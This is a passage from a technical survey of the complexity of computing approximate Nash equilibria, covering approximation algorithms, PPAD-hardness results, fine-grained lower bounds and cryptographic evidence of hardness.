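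Etessami uses these questions to find a strong approximation by repeated halving. The search starts with a box that contains all profiles, cuts it in half along one coordinate, and keeps a half that contains an exact equilibrium. For a game with ten probabilities and an error of one in a million, this takes about 200 questions. The method extends to all of FIXP if we introduce a variable for each gate. For example, the gate z = max{a, b} becomes the constraints z ≥ a, z ≥ b and (z − a)(z − b) = 0.

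Polynomial-memory algorithms for such questions have existed since the late 1980s, so strong approximation is in PSPACE. In October 2026, new proofs lowered this bound to the counting hierarchy, a sequence of classes inside PSPACE that starts with P. At each further level, an algorithm can determine whether most strings in an exponentially large set pass a test from the level below. In February, *Hilbert's Nullstellensatz is in the Counting Hierarchy* (2026) had shown that the corresponding problem for complex numbers is in the hierarchy. In June, *Intractability of Hilbert's Nullstellensatz implies algebraic hardness of permanent* (2026) still listed the real case as open.

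The proof in the *OpenAI Math Collection* covers the existential theory of the reals and sentences that alternate between "there is" and "for all" a fixed number of times. Meiburg (2026), *∃ℝ ⊆ CH*, gives a separate proof, which ChatGPT wrote in September. This proof places the existential theory at the fourth level of the counting hierarchy, compared with the 26th in OpenAI's proof.

Together with the halving method, this means that a polynomial-time algorithm with access to the fourth level of the counting hierarchy can find a strong approximation for any problem in FIXP. So none of these approximation problems is PSPACE-complete unless the counting hierarchy equals PSPACE. By contrast, finding an equilibrium that the Lemke–Howson algorithm reaches is PSPACE-complete even with two players.

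The result on alternating sentences applies to the gap between weak and strong approximation. A game has an ε-approximate equilibrium far from every exact one if there is an ε-approximate equilibrium x such that every profile y is either not an equilibrium or far from x. Deciding whether a game has such an x is therefore also in the counting hierarchy.

Meiburg also lowers the bound for square-root sum and PosSLP from the fourth level to the second. This does not put either problem in NP, so the obstacle to placing strong approximation in NP remains.

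## How closely an equilibrium can be approximated

When payoffs range from 0 to 1, few players would object to a profile in which nobody can gain more than 0.01 by deviating. The hardness results described so far for two-player games do not rule out finding such a profile quickly, because they apply only when the permitted error ε shrinks as the game grows. Two-player games are easier when ε is fixed, because some approximate equilibrium always uses only a few actions. In games with many players, finding an approximate equilibrium can be as hard with a fixed error as with a tiny one.

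### Sampling from an equilibrium

Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta found the basic algorithm for two players in 2003. They consider an exact equilibrium (x*, y*) of a game with n actions for each player and payoffs between 0 and 1. They draw k of the row player's actions at random according to x*, and define x as the strategy that picks an entry of this list uniformly at random. They construct y from y* in the same way.

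The payoff of any row against y is an average of k independent draws, whose expected value is the row's payoff against y*. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, the two payoffs differ by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2·exp(−kε²/2). There are n rows and n columns, so the probability that any of these 2n payoffs is off by more than ε/2 is at most

4n·exp(−kε²/2),

which is less than 1 if k > 2·ln(4n)/ε². For such a k, some pair of lists therefore gets all 2n payoffs right to within ε/2.

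This pair is an ε-approximate equilibrium. Every row in the first list has positive probability in x*, so it is a best reply to y* and earns the highest possible payoff, v, against y*. Against y, it earns at least v − ε/2, and no row earns more than v + ε/2. The row player can therefore gain at most ε by deviating, and the same argument works for the column player.

The algorithm does not need x* or y*, which appear only in the proof that a good pair exists. It checks every pair of lists of length k. There are at most n²ᵏ pairs, so the running time is n^O(log n/ε²), which is quasi-polynomial for a fixed ε. For comparison, n^(log₂ n) is 2¹⁰⁰ at n = 1,024, while 2ⁿ is 2¹⁰²⁴. When n is about a million, they are about 2⁴⁰⁰ and 2 to the power of a million. The algorithm is still useless in practice. With 1,000 actions and an error as large as 1/2, the bound requires lists of 67 actions, and each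 player has up to 10²⁰¹ such lists.

### What polynomial-time algorithms achieve

A much simpler method guarantees an error of 1/2 in polynomial time:

1. Choose any action a for the row player.
2. Let b be the column player's best reply to a.
3. Let c be the row player's best reply to b.
4. The row player plays a and c with probability 1/2 each, and the column player plays b.

The row player plays a best reply half the time and can lose at most 1 the other half, so she can gain at most 1/2 on average by deviating. The column player can gain nothing by deviating when the row player chooses a, and at most 1 when she chooses c, so his average gain is also at most 1/2.

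Halving the row player's payoffs in the earlier game with strategies Top, Bottom, Left and Right puts them between 0 and 1. If the row player starts with Top, the column player's best reply is Right, and the row player's best reply to Right is Bottom. The row player then mixes Top and Bottom evenly and earns 0.25, but could earn 0.5 from Bottom alone. The column player earns 0.5 from either action, so the error is 0.25, which is better than the guarantee.

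Better algorithms have lowered the guaranteed error in several steps. Most of these guarantees hold up to an extra error δ, which can be made as small as we like, though a smaller δ requires a longer running time.

| Error | Found by |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | Kontogiannis, Panagopoulou and Spirakis |
| 0.5, then 0.382 | Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou |
| 0.364 | Bosse, Byrka and Markakis |
| 0.3393 | Tsaknakis and Spirakis |
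| 1/3 | Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis |
| 0.3095 | Li and Li |

Tsaknakis and Spirakis's algorithm minimises the larger of the two players' possible gains from switching strategy. It adjusts both strategies in small steps until no further step lowers this gain by much. The result may still be a poor approximation, so the algorithm builds a better profile using a second strategy for each player, which comes from the linear program that tests for further improvement. Its guarantee remained the best known for fifteen years, until a refinement reached 1/3. A sharper analysis could not improve either guarantee, because each algorithm does no better than its guarantee on some games.

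*A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, October 2026) keeps the descent phase and adds new ways of mixing the strategies it produces. OpenAI's Codex proposed the candidate algorithms and developed the proof of the guarantee. The analysis treats each expected payoff as an unknown number and collects the inequalities that the algorithm's steps guarantee. The largest error consistent with these inequalities is an upper bound on the error in every game, whatever its size. For the four-step method above, this bound is exactly 1/2.

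*Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (2026) gives algorithms that achieve an error of 1 − 1/√2 ≈ 0.293 for symmetric two-player games. Guarantees get weaker as the number of players grows. The best guarantee for three players is an error of 1/2, and a general method for k players gives 1 − 1/k.

### Circuits with an undefined value

With many players, the sampling algorithm takes exponential time because it has to try lists for all of them at once, so it does not rule out a proof of PPAD-hardness at a fixed error. The input of such a game lists payoffs for small groups of players instead of a full table. Aviad Rubinstein gave the first such proof. He showed that, for some constant ε, it is PPAD-hard to assign the nodes of a generalised circuit values that satisfy every gate to within ε. Hardness for games follows because small groups of players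 can simulate the gates.

Since this constant is extremely small, an error of 0.001, which would satisfy most users, could still have been easy to achieve. Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2022), in *PURE-CIRCUIT*, obtained large constants by starting from a much cruder problem. Each node of a Pure-Circuit instance holds 0, 1 or the undefined value ⊥, and the circuit may contain loops. Three types of gate are enough:

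| Gate | Rule |
|---|---|
| NOT | turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0 |
| OR | gives 1 if either input is 1, and 0 if both are 0 |
| PURIFY | has two outputs, which both copy an input of 0 or 1; if the input is ⊥, at least one output is 0 or 1 |

When no rule applies, an output can take any of the three values. Without ⊥, some circuits, such as three NOT gates in a ring, would have no solution. PURIFY is needed because otherwise setting every node to ⊥ would always be a solution. The rule that OR gives 1 when one input is 1 and the other is ⊥ also matters. Deligkas and colleagues proved that the problem is PPAD-complete, but that it can be solved in polynomial time if we weaken any of these rules.

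In a small example, a node u is the input to a PURIFY gate with outputs v and w, and u is itself set to NOT(v OR w). If u is 0, then v and w are 0, so u should be 1. If u is 1, then v and w are 1, so u should be 0. Hence u must be ⊥, and at least one of v and w must be 0 or 1. Neither can be 1, because that would force u to be 0. So in every solution, one of v and w is 0 and the other is ⊥.

The hardness proof starts from a version of Sperner's problem in N dimensions, on a grid with M points along each side. Every grid point has a label of + or − for each coordinate. The label is + at the lower end of that coordinate's range and − at the upper end, and the task is to find neighbouring points that between them have both labels for every coordinate. The circuit stores each coordinate as M bits, where the number of ones gives the position, and works in four stages:

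1. Trees of PURIFY gates make many copies of the stored point. In each tree at most one copy of the bit is undefined, so most copies of the point contain no undefined bits.
2. A separate circuit computes the labels of each copy, with + as 1 and − as 0.
3. For each coordinate, AND and OR gates sort the labels from all the copies. An AND gate finds the smaller of two bits and an OR gate the larger, so the zeros collect at one end and the ones at the other, with any undefined values between them.
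4. The circuit picks M widely spaced entries from each sorted list and feeds them back as the stored bits of that coordinate. The undefined values are so few and so close together that it picks at most one of them.

Each coordinate has at most one undefined bit, so the good copies all represent neighbouring grid points. If they all had the label + for some coordinate, the circuit would feed back only ones. The coordinate would then be at its upper end, where the label is −, which is a contradiction. By the same argument, they cannot all have the label −. Both labels therefore appear in every coordinate, so the good copies solve Sperner's problem.

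Reductions from Pure-Circuit lose so little accuracy that some of the resulting hardness thresholds are exact. In an ε-well-supported equilibrium, players use only actions whose expected payoffs are within ε of the best. Finding one in a two-action polymatrix game is PPAD-hard for every ε < 1/3, but there is a polynomial-time algorithm for ε = 1/3. Later work showed that finding an ordinary ε-approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every ε < 1/2 in two-action graphical games, where each player's payoff depends only on her own and her neighbours' actions. At ε = 1/2, all players can choose uniformly at random, because the average of two payoffs between 0 and 1 is at most 1/2 below the larger one.

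For generalised circuits, Deligkas and colleagues proved hardness for ε < 1/10, and the only known algorithm set every node to 1/2, which satisfies every gate to within 1/2. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (October 2026) found in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* that the exact threshold is 1/6. They prove hardness for smaller ε by building a PURIFY gate out of twelve ordinary gates. At ε = 1/6, their algorithm starts with no information about any node and refines what is known about a node when its gate's inputs require it. Each update adds information, so the algorithm ends in polynomial time, with every node set to 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 or 5/6.

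An algorithm that works for one error ε may not work for a larger one, because a logical gate treats any input within ε of 0 as a 0, and a larger ε brings more inputs into that range. For example, if ε is 1/6, a NOT gate with input 0.18 can output 0.5. If ε is 0.2, the same input counts as 0, so the output must be at least 0.8. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos therefore also had to find algorithms for errors between 1/6 and 1/2.

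### A hypothesis for two players

With two players, finding an ε-approximate equilibrium for a constant ε is probably not PPAD-hard. If it were, the sampling algorithm would solve every problem in PPAD in quasi-polynomial time. To show that the sampling algorithm is nearly the best possible, we need a stronger assumption than that PPAD contains hard problems. The exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, or ETH for PPAD, is the statement that solving END-OF-LINE with circuits of total size m takes time

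2^(m/(log m)ᶜ) for some constant c.

In *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, Rubinstein (2016) proved that, under this hypothesis, there is a constant ε for which finding an ε-approximate equilibrium of an n × n game takes time n^((log n)^(1−o(1))). Because the o(1) term tends to zero as n grows, this bound almost matches the running time of the sampling algorithm. The proof translates an END-OF-LINE instance of size m into a game with about 2^√m actions per player. Since log₂ n is about √m, the time 2ᵐ is about 2^((log₂ n)²) = n^(log₂ n).

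The game is again an imitation game for a map f, so its equilibria give points x close to f(x). The proof is difficult for two reasons. First, when ε is constant, an approximate equilibrium is roughly correct in most coordinates but not necessarily all, so f must move a constant fraction of the coordinates wherever there is no solution. Second, an action in a game of this size can encode only about √m bits, so a player must be able to compute a coordinate of f(x) from about √m coordinates of x.

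To make f move many coordinates, Rubinstein represents each vertex u of the END-OF-LINE graph by a codeword E(u) from an error-correcting code. Any two codewords differ in a constant fraction of their bits, so every step along a path is a large move. But this seems to make the computation impossible, because a typical bit of a codeword depends on a constant fraction of the bits of u. Rubinstein therefore first rewrites the graph so that each step from u to the next vertex u′ changes only a few bits of the vertex's name. The code is linear, so

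E(u′) = E(u) + E(u′ − u).

A player can compute any bit of E(u′) from the same bit of E(u) and the few bits that change. In the rewritten graph only some strings are valid names, so f must also account for whether a name is valid. Each codeword therefore comes with a proof of validity that a player can check by reading about √m bits.

The ε in this theorem is not known, but it is far below the 0.3095 that Li and Li achieve. Nobody knows at which error between these two values the problem stops having a polynomial-time algorithm.

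### When a few gates may fail

A year earlier, *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein, 2015) had derived a similar lower bound with a much shorter proof, but it relied on an unproved conjecture. The proof starts from a game with m small players on each side. Each small player has two actions and interacts with three small players on the other side. Each side then becomes one player in a two-player game, and that player divides her small players into blocks of size √m. Her action is to pick one block and an action for every small player in it, so she has about 2^√m actions.

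Suppose there are 10,000 small players on each side. Each side is divided into 100 blocks of 100, which gives 10,000 pairs of blocks. The small players have 30,000 interactions between them, so a pair of blocks contains three on average. The two players' payoffs can therefore depend on how the small players in their chosen blocks interact. This technique is called birthday repetition, after the surprisingly high chance that two people in a small group share a birthday. An additional game of hide-and-seek makes the players use all their blocks almost equally often. In this game, one player tries to name a set of half the blocks that contains the block the other chose.

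Each player's payoff is an average over all her small players, so an approximate equilibrium of the two-player game can leave a small fraction of them with much to gain from changing strategy, as long as most have little to gain. The proof therefore works only if it is already hard to find a strategy profile in which most small players, but not necessarily all, have little to gain.

Babichenko and colleagues conjectured a "PCP for PPAD". In terms of circuits, the conjecture is that, for some constants ε > 0 and γ > 0, it is PPAD-hard to find values that satisfy all but a fraction γ of the gates of a generalised circuit to within ε. PCP stands for "probabilistically checkable proof", a proof that one can test by reading a few randomly chosen bits. Here the proof is a list of values for the circuit's nodes. If more than a fraction γ of the gates fail, checking about 1/γ random gates will probably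 reveal a failure, however large the circuit is. The original conjecture also requires the translation from END-OF-LINE to be quasilinear, meaning that it multiplies the instance's length by at most a power of the logarithm of that length. Exponential lower bounds for END-OF-LINE would then carry over to circuits with failing gates.

The proof in the *OpenAI Math Collection*, which an internal OpenAI model produced, covers the quasilinear form of the conjecture. It was one of 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, as Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, reported the next morning. The following problems are now PPAD-hard for some constant error without any further assumption:

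- finding a profile in which most players have little to gain, in polymatrix games with two actions and at most three neighbours per player;
- finding a two-player equilibrium where the error is relative, so that no player can gain more than a fixed fraction of her payoff;
- dividing indivisible goods by giving people nearly equal amounts of artificial money, with a small clearing error;
- the room-assignment market that Panageas and colleagues studied, and the Fisher markets with slightly suboptimal bundles that Deligkas and colleagues studied.

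One of the theorems on correlated equilibria in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* also loses its condition.

The problem stops being hard once more than a fifth of the gates may fail, because Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos gave a polynomial-time algorithm for that case for every constant ε > 0. A circuit is hard to solve only because of its loops. Ignoring slightly more than a quarter of the gates is always enough to break the circuit into parts whose loops involve only a bounded number of nodes, and an algorithm can solve each part by trying all values on a fixed grid. Comparing the result with two simpler assignments lowers the fraction from a quarter to a fifth.

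### Errors that shrink slowly

The sampling algorithm's exponent is proportional to 1/ε², so halving the error raises the running time to the fourth power. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) showed that the exponent cannot be made much smaller, assuming PCP for PPAD and ETH for PPAD. PCP for PPAD has since been proved, but ETH for PPAD has not. The theorem gives a lower bound of n^((log n/ε²)^(1−o(1))) for errors that shrink as n grows, but more slowly than 1/√n. Golowich produced the results with GPT-5.6 Sol.

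Ordinary birthday repetition gives only 1/ε in the exponent. With blocks of size b, a pair of blocks contains on the order of b²/m interactions, and ε must be smaller than this or it will hide the payoffs that matter. So b must be about √(εm). Since log n is about b, up to smaller factors, m is about (log n)²/ε, and the time 2ᵐ is about n^(log n/ε). Golowich gives one player large blocks and the other small blocks of size t. The player with large blocks can choose only from a small set of combinations within each block, which keeps the number of actions down, and mixtures of these combinations still cover all the values that the proof needs. The payoffs that matter then have size t/√m instead of t²/m. With ε of this size, m is about (log n)²/ε², which gives the full exponent of log n/ε².

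The transition from polynomial-time computation to hardness is sharper in anonymous games, where payoffs depend only on how many opponents choose each action. With n players and a fixed number of actions, a polynomial-time algorithm achieves an error of n^(−a) for any constant a below 1. Assuming ETH for PPAD, *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* shows that achieving an error of 1/n requires quasi-polynomial time, even with three actions.

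### Every error below 1

When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, every profile is a 1-approximate equilibrium. The guarantee of 1 − 1/k for k players approaches this trivial value as k grows, and it was unclear whether some fixed error below 1, such as 0.99, could be achieved in polynomial time for every number of players. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) proved that, under ETH for PPAD, every ε below 1 has a fixed number of players C for which finding an ε-approximate equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time, so no such error is achievable. For ε = 0.99, C must be more than 100, because the 1 − 1/k guarantee already achieves this error for up to 100 players.

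The proof starts with a game G in which a small error is hard to achieve, and builds a game with C players in which even a large error is hard to achieve. Each of the C players submits a list of t action profiles of G, each giving one action for every player in G. Every list starts with the same weight, and the payoff rule filters the lists in t rounds. In each round it scores the current entries by how well their actions would do in G against the current mix of entries. It lowers the weights of lists with low scores until the total weight falls to a fixed fraction q of what it was. A player gets 1 if her list still has its full weight at the end, and 0 otherwise.

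The players' average payoff is at most qᵗ, whatever they do. If q is 0.9, for example, this is less than 0.01 after 44 rounds. To recover an equilibrium of G, we apply the same filter to the average of the C players' mixed strategies. If nearly all the weight in some round is on entries whose scores are close to the highest, the frequencies of the actions in those entries form an approximate equilibrium of G. Otherwise, every round has enough low-scoring entries to absorb the whole reduction, so a list made of the highest-scoring entry from each round never loses weight. Any player could then earn almost 1 by submitting this list, while the players' average payoff is almost 0. That is impossible in an ε-approximate equilibrium, so some round must yield an approximate equilibrium of G.

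The players' lists are random draws from their mixed strategies, so the filter in the game differs slightly from the filter in the recovery. The difference shrinks like 1/√C and does not depend on the number of actions in G. A constant C is therefore large enough, and the full payoff table has polynomial size. The result also holds if a fixed fraction of the players, such as 99 per cent, could gain any amount by deviating.

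### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

ETH for PPAD is modelled on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT with n variables takes time at least 2^(δn) for some constant δ > 0. OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm refuted the original hypothesis. Dias and Lima (2026) explain in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* that the algorithm's running time has an exponent of order n/√(log n) when the number of clauses is at most a constant times n.

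This algorithm also applies to END-OF-LINE. A logical formula can express that a string is a solution, using one variable and a few clauses for each gate in the circuits. For circuits of total size m, the algorithm therefore finds a solution in time exponential in a quantity of order m/√(log m). A version of ETH for PPAD with an exponent proportional to m would now be false. But the hypothesis as Babichenko and colleagues stated it allows the exponent to be smaller by a factor of any power of log m, and the new algorithm reduces it by a factor of only about √(log m), so Deng and colleagues point out that the refutation does not contradict ETH for PPAD.

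The saving is also far too small to matter in practice. Dias and Lima traced the constants through OpenAI's proof for formulas with at most a constant number of clauses per variable. They found that the guaranteed running time is better than trying all 2ⁿ assignments only if the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

A much faster algorithm for END-OF-LINE would not necessarily make approximate equilibria of two-player games easy to find. Suppose the best possible running time for END-OF-LINE were 2^(m^0.9). In a game with n ≈ 2^√m actions per player, that is about n^((log n)^0.8), which still grows faster than any polynomial in n. A polynomial-time algorithm that finds ε-approximate equilibria for every constant ε would also solve END-OF-LINE in time of about 2^√m.

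## The evidence that no fast algorithm exists

Nobody has proved that PPAD contains a problem without a polynomial-time algorithm. Such a proof would show that P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, every problem in PPAD is easy. For example, in an END-OF-LINE instance whose vertices are strings of n bits, "Is there a solution that begins with 0?" is a question in NP, since any such solution proves that the answer is yes. If P = NP, a computer can answer it quickly, fix the first bit accordingly, and then do the same for the second bit. After n questions it has a complete solution. The same method works for every total search problem. But as far as anyone knows, PPAD could be easy even if P ≠ NP.

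The completeness results do not fill this gap, because they show only that Nash equilibria, market prices and fixed points are equally hard to find, which would also be true if all of them were easy. The reductions turn many unsolved problems into one. This is some evidence of hardness, since game theorists, economists and optimisers had searched separately for fast algorithms and found none. But a long record of failure is weak evidence. The Exponential Time Hypothesis had stood for about 25 years before OpenAI refuted it with a machine-checked proof (Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*). According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), a refutation implies faster algorithms for vertex cover, independent set and many other problems. A stronger case for hardness needs evidence from outside PPAD's own unsolved problems.

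### Algorithms that only evaluate the map

In 1989 Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis proved a lower bound for deterministic algorithms that use a map only by evaluating it at points. In the worst case, the number of evaluations needed to find an approximate fixed point grows exponentially with the number of digits of accuracy and with the dimension. The bound holds no matter how much computing the algorithm does between evaluations.

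The reason is easiest to see for END-OF-LINE when the circuits are hidden and an algorithm can query any of M strings to get the strings before and after it. Suppose an opponent builds the graph during the search, choosing answers that prolong the search. When the algorithm queries a string off the path so far, the opponent declares it isolated. When the algorithm queries the last string on the path, the opponent extends the path to a string that has not come up yet. Each query uses up at most one new string, and no queried string is a solution, so the opponent can continue for almost M queries, which is almost 2ⁿ for strings of n bits. All the answers fit a single graph, so the algorithm would have been just as slow if that graph had been fixed from the start.

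To get a continuous map, Hirsch and his co-authors hide a path of this kind in a cube. The map moves points near the path along it and all other points in other directions, much as in the coloured cube described earlier. *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014) adapts the construction and lists the properties that make it work: the displacement changes gradually from point to point, stays above a fixed size everywhere except at the end of the path, and depends only on the part of the path nearby. An evaluation far from the path therefore shows only that the path does not pass there. *The Query Complexity of Local Search and Brouwer in Rounds* (2021) uses a version in which the side length of the grid grows only linearly, turning a path on a grid with n points along each side into a fixed-point problem on a grid with 24n + 7 points along each side.

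In the plane, an algorithm can find the end of the path without querying every cell. On a grid with M cells along each side, it can query the cells on the middle line and count how often the path crosses in each direction to determine which half contains the end. Repeatedly halving the remaining region this way takes about 3M queries instead of M². For an accuracy of ten decimal places, M is about 10¹⁰, so the algorithm still needs about 30 billion queries, and each further digit multiplies that number by ten.

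The bound applies to Scarf's algorithm and any other method that treats f as a black box, but not to an algorithm that reads the program for f and exploits how it works. For games the bound is weaker still. A two-player game with N actions per player has only 2N² payoffs, so an algorithm can query them all and obtain a complete description of the game. With n players and two actions each, finding an ε-approximate equilibrium takes a number of payoff queries exponential in n, but the payoff table is itself exponentially long.

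### Two players who know only their own payoffs

Suppose Alice and Bob play a game with N actions each, and each knows only their own payoff table. They want to agree on an ε-approximate equilibrium while exchanging as few bits as possible. Alice can send Bob her whole table, which takes about N² bits, and Bob can then find an equilibrium alone. Göös and Rubinstein (2018) proved in *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* that, for some constant ε, any method needs nearly as many bits, at least N^(2−o(1)), even if it uses randomness. The best earlier lower bound was Nᵟ for a small constant δ.

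In some approximate equilibrium, each player uses a list of about log N actions. Writing this equilibrium down takes only about (log N)² bits, so nearly all the communication goes into finding it.

Correlated equilibria are much cheaper. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a looser notion still, players must decide whether to obey the mediator before they hear the recommendation. Up to constant factors, the known bounds at the time of the proof were:

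| Approximate equilibrium | Bits exchanged | Payoffs an algorithm must look up |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | at least N^(2−o(1)) | at least N^(2−o(1)) |
| correlated | at most N log N | at least N |
| coarse correlated | at most a power of log N | about N, up to logarithmic factors |

For N = 1,000, N² is a million and N·log₂ N is about 10,000.

The proof starts from the hidden path again, in four steps:

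1. Göös and Rubinstein choose a network with M vertices in which each vertex has only a few possible neighbours. One bit for each possible edge determines whether it is in the graph. Any randomised algorithm has to look at nearly M of these bits to find the end of a path.
2. They split every bit between the players. Alice and Bob each hold one symbol from a small alphabet, and only the two symbols together determine the bit. A "lifting theorem" then turns the bound on bits looked at into a bound on bits exchanged.
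3. They turn the graph into a continuous map in about log M dimensions. To compute one coordinate of the map's output, a player needs only a few facts about the graph near one vertex and a random sample of the input's coordinates.
4. They turn the map into a game. For the bound to be almost quadratic, a graph with M vertices has to become a game with only about √M actions per player.

This result needs no unproved assumption, and it limits how quickly players can reach an equilibrium when each knows only their own payoffs. But it doesn't limit computing time, which the model doesn't count. N² bits is a polynomial amount, and someone who already has both payoff tables needs no communication. The constant ε in the result is also small. For ε = 0.382, Czumaj and others found a method in which the number of bits exchanged is only a power of log N.

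### Convex relaxations

Many of the best approximation algorithms solve an easier, convex version of a problem and then convert the result into a solution to the original problem, a step called rounding. The sum-of-squares method is the strongest general scheme of this type. For a game, it searches for a list of numbers that could be the averages, over a randomly drawn equilibrium, of all products of at most d of the players' probabilities. The numbers must satisfy the equilibrium conditions, and the average they imply for any squared polynomial must not be negative. With n actions per player, a computer can find such a list in time n^O(d), but the list need not come from real equilibria. For d = 2 and without the condition on squares, the list describes a correlated equilibrium.

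Lower bounds for relaxations usually compare the best value of the easier problem with the best value of the original. When any equilibrium will do, there is no value to compare, so *Sum-of-Squares meets Nash*, by Kothari and Mehta, studies the rounding step instead. In its model, the rounding algorithm receives the list of averages but not the payoffs. The algorithm has unlimited computing time and can submit candidate equilibria one at a time, and it is told whether each is correct.

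One lower-bound proof uses a large family of games that all have the same list of averages, but in which no strategy profile is an approximate equilibrium of more than one game. An algorithm cannot tell these games apart until it guesses correctly, and each guess can be right for only one game, so in the worst case it needs at least as many guesses as there are games. For errors of order 1/n⁴ or less, either the relaxation takes exponential time or the number of guesses is exponential in n. For some constant error, either the relaxation's running time or the number of guesses must be n^Ω(log n), which matches the running time of the sampling algorithm of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta.

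Rubinstein's lower bound for constant error assumes ETH for PPAD. Kothari and Mehta's lower bound needs no unproven assumption, but it applies only to a restricted class of algorithms. The class includes the sampling algorithm and several well-known graph-partitioning methods. It excludes any algorithm that returns to the payoff tables after solving the relaxation, so the bound doesn't apply to Lemke–Howson or to the descent method of Tsaknakis and Spirakis.

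### PPAD and its relatives

Several classes of total search problems rest on arguments like the one behind PPAD:

| Class | Task |
|---|---|
| PPAD | given the start of a directed path, find any other end of a path |
| PPADS | given the start of a directed path, find a vertex where a path stops |
| PPA | given one end of an undirected path, find another end |
| PPP | given a circuit that maps n-bit strings to n-bit strings, find two strings with the same output or one whose output is 0ⁿ |

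PPA contains PPAD because we can ignore the directions of the edges. PPP contains PPADS, and therefore PPAD. To show this, we map each vertex to its successor, each isolated vertex to itself, and each vertex where a path stops to the known start, 0ⁿ. No edge leads into 0ⁿ, so every solution to the PPP problem includes a vertex where a path stops.

Most researchers think that there are no other inclusions between these four classes. Proving this would imply P ≠ NP, as *Randomized Separations in Black-Box TFNP* (June 2026) notes. In 1998, Paul Beame and others proved separations between black-box versions of the classes, where algorithms can only evaluate the circuits. They showed, for instance, that PPP does not contain PPA. Much later work showed that PPP does not contain PLS either, as *On Pigeonhole Principles and Ramsey in TFNP* (2024) recounts. *Randomized Separations in Black-Box TFNP*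 extended the separations that start from PPAD, PPA and PPP to randomised reductions.

All known inclusions between such classes also hold for black boxes, including those that make CLS equal to the intersection of PPAD and PLS. *Separations in Proof Complexity and TFNP* (2022) concludes that a black-box separation rules out any proof of inclusion by existing techniques. All four classes could still equal P despite such a separation.

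PPAD is the smallest of the four classes, so evidence that it is hard applies to the others, but evidence that one of the others is hard need not apply to PPAD. For example, hash functions compress long inputs into short outputs, and cryptographers rely on nobody being able to find two inputs with the same output. If such functions exist, PPP contains hard problems, but there is no comparably simple argument for PPAD.

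### Codes that a fast algorithm would break

The strongest evidence that no fast algorithm exists comes from cryptography. If breaking a code reduces to finding a Nash equilibrium, then a fast equilibrium algorithm would also break the code, which people outside game theory have tried hard to do.

Nir Bitansky, Omer Paneth and Alon Rosen found the first such reduction in 2015. Their hard instances are long lines on which the i-th vertex consists of the number i and a tag that can be computed only with a secret key. The successor circuit contains the key and uses it to check the tag of vertex i and output vertex i + 1. A standard conversion makes the line reversible, which supplies the predecessor circuit. They used indistinguishability obfuscation to stop a solver from reading the key out of the circuit. This technique scrambles programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs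 of the same size a scrambled version came from.

An earlier argument that PPAD is hard assumed a strong form of obfuscation and one-way functions that resist attacks running for slightly less than exponential time. In 2016 Garg, Pandey and Srinivasan weakened this requirement to resistance against polynomial-time attacks. The obfuscation methods available then were unreliable, and *Can PPAD Hardness be Based on Standard Cryptographic Assumptions?* (Rosen, Segev and Shahaf, 2016) describes "devastating attacks" on them and their building blocks. Later methods rest on three better-founded assumptions, but the argument that PPAD is hard fails if any one of them is false.

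Another approach needs no secret inside the circuit. It relies on a calculation that seems to have no shortcut, such as repeated squaring modulo a large number N:

g → g² → g⁴ → g⁸ → ⋯ (mod N).

Anyone who knows the prime factors of N can find the result without doing every squaring. For N = 77 = 7 × 11 and g = 2, ten squarings give 2¹⁰²⁴. Powers of 2 modulo 77 repeat after 60 steps, where 60 = (7 − 1)(11 − 1), and 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the result is 2⁴ = 16. Without the factors of a large N, no known method is much faster than squaring step by step.

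To turn the chain into an END-OF-LINE instance, the circuits must recognise which strings lie on it. Each vertex therefore contains the current value and short proofs that it is correct. To prove that T squarings take g to h, a prover gives the value μ at the halfway point. This leaves two claims, that T/2 squarings take g to μ and that T/2 squarings take μ to h. A random number r combines them into one claim, that T/2 squarings take gʳμ to μʳh. Forty halvings reduce a claim about a trillion squarings to a claim about one, which is easy to check. The prover computes r by hashing the claim, so the proof requires no interaction.

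Each correct value must also have only one proof that anyone can find. A second proof would be another valid vertex, and could start a false path whose end is easy to find. *PPAD is as Hard as LWE and Iterated Squaring* (Bitansky, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2022) achieves this by proving many claims at once. It splits each of λ claims into two shorter ones, then forms λ new claims, each by multiplying a random selection of the 2λ shorter ones. If any shorter claim is false, each new claim is true with probability at most 1/2, so all of them are true with probability at most 1/2^λ. The same bound applies if a prover departs from the prescribed proof in one place.

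The security of the hash function depends on learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving linear equations modulo a number when every right-hand side contains a small random error. Any efficient algorithm that solves these END-OF-LINE instances with more than negligible probability would give an efficient way either to shorten repeated squaring or to solve LWE. Earlier proofs in this line needed stronger assumptions, under which a polynomial-time algorithm for PPAD might have led only to much slower attacks. The main results are:

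| Year | Assumptions under which PPAD is hard |
|---|---|
| 2020 | repeated squaring and LWE both resist nearly exponential attacks |
| 2020 | a problem about bilinear groups is hard, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true |
| 2021 | LWE resists nearly exponential attacks |
| 2022 | the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem resists nearly exponential attacks |
| 2022 | repeated squaring and LWE resist polynomial-time attacks |
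| 2025 | LWE resists polynomial-time attacks, and some calculations with limited memory have no shortcut |
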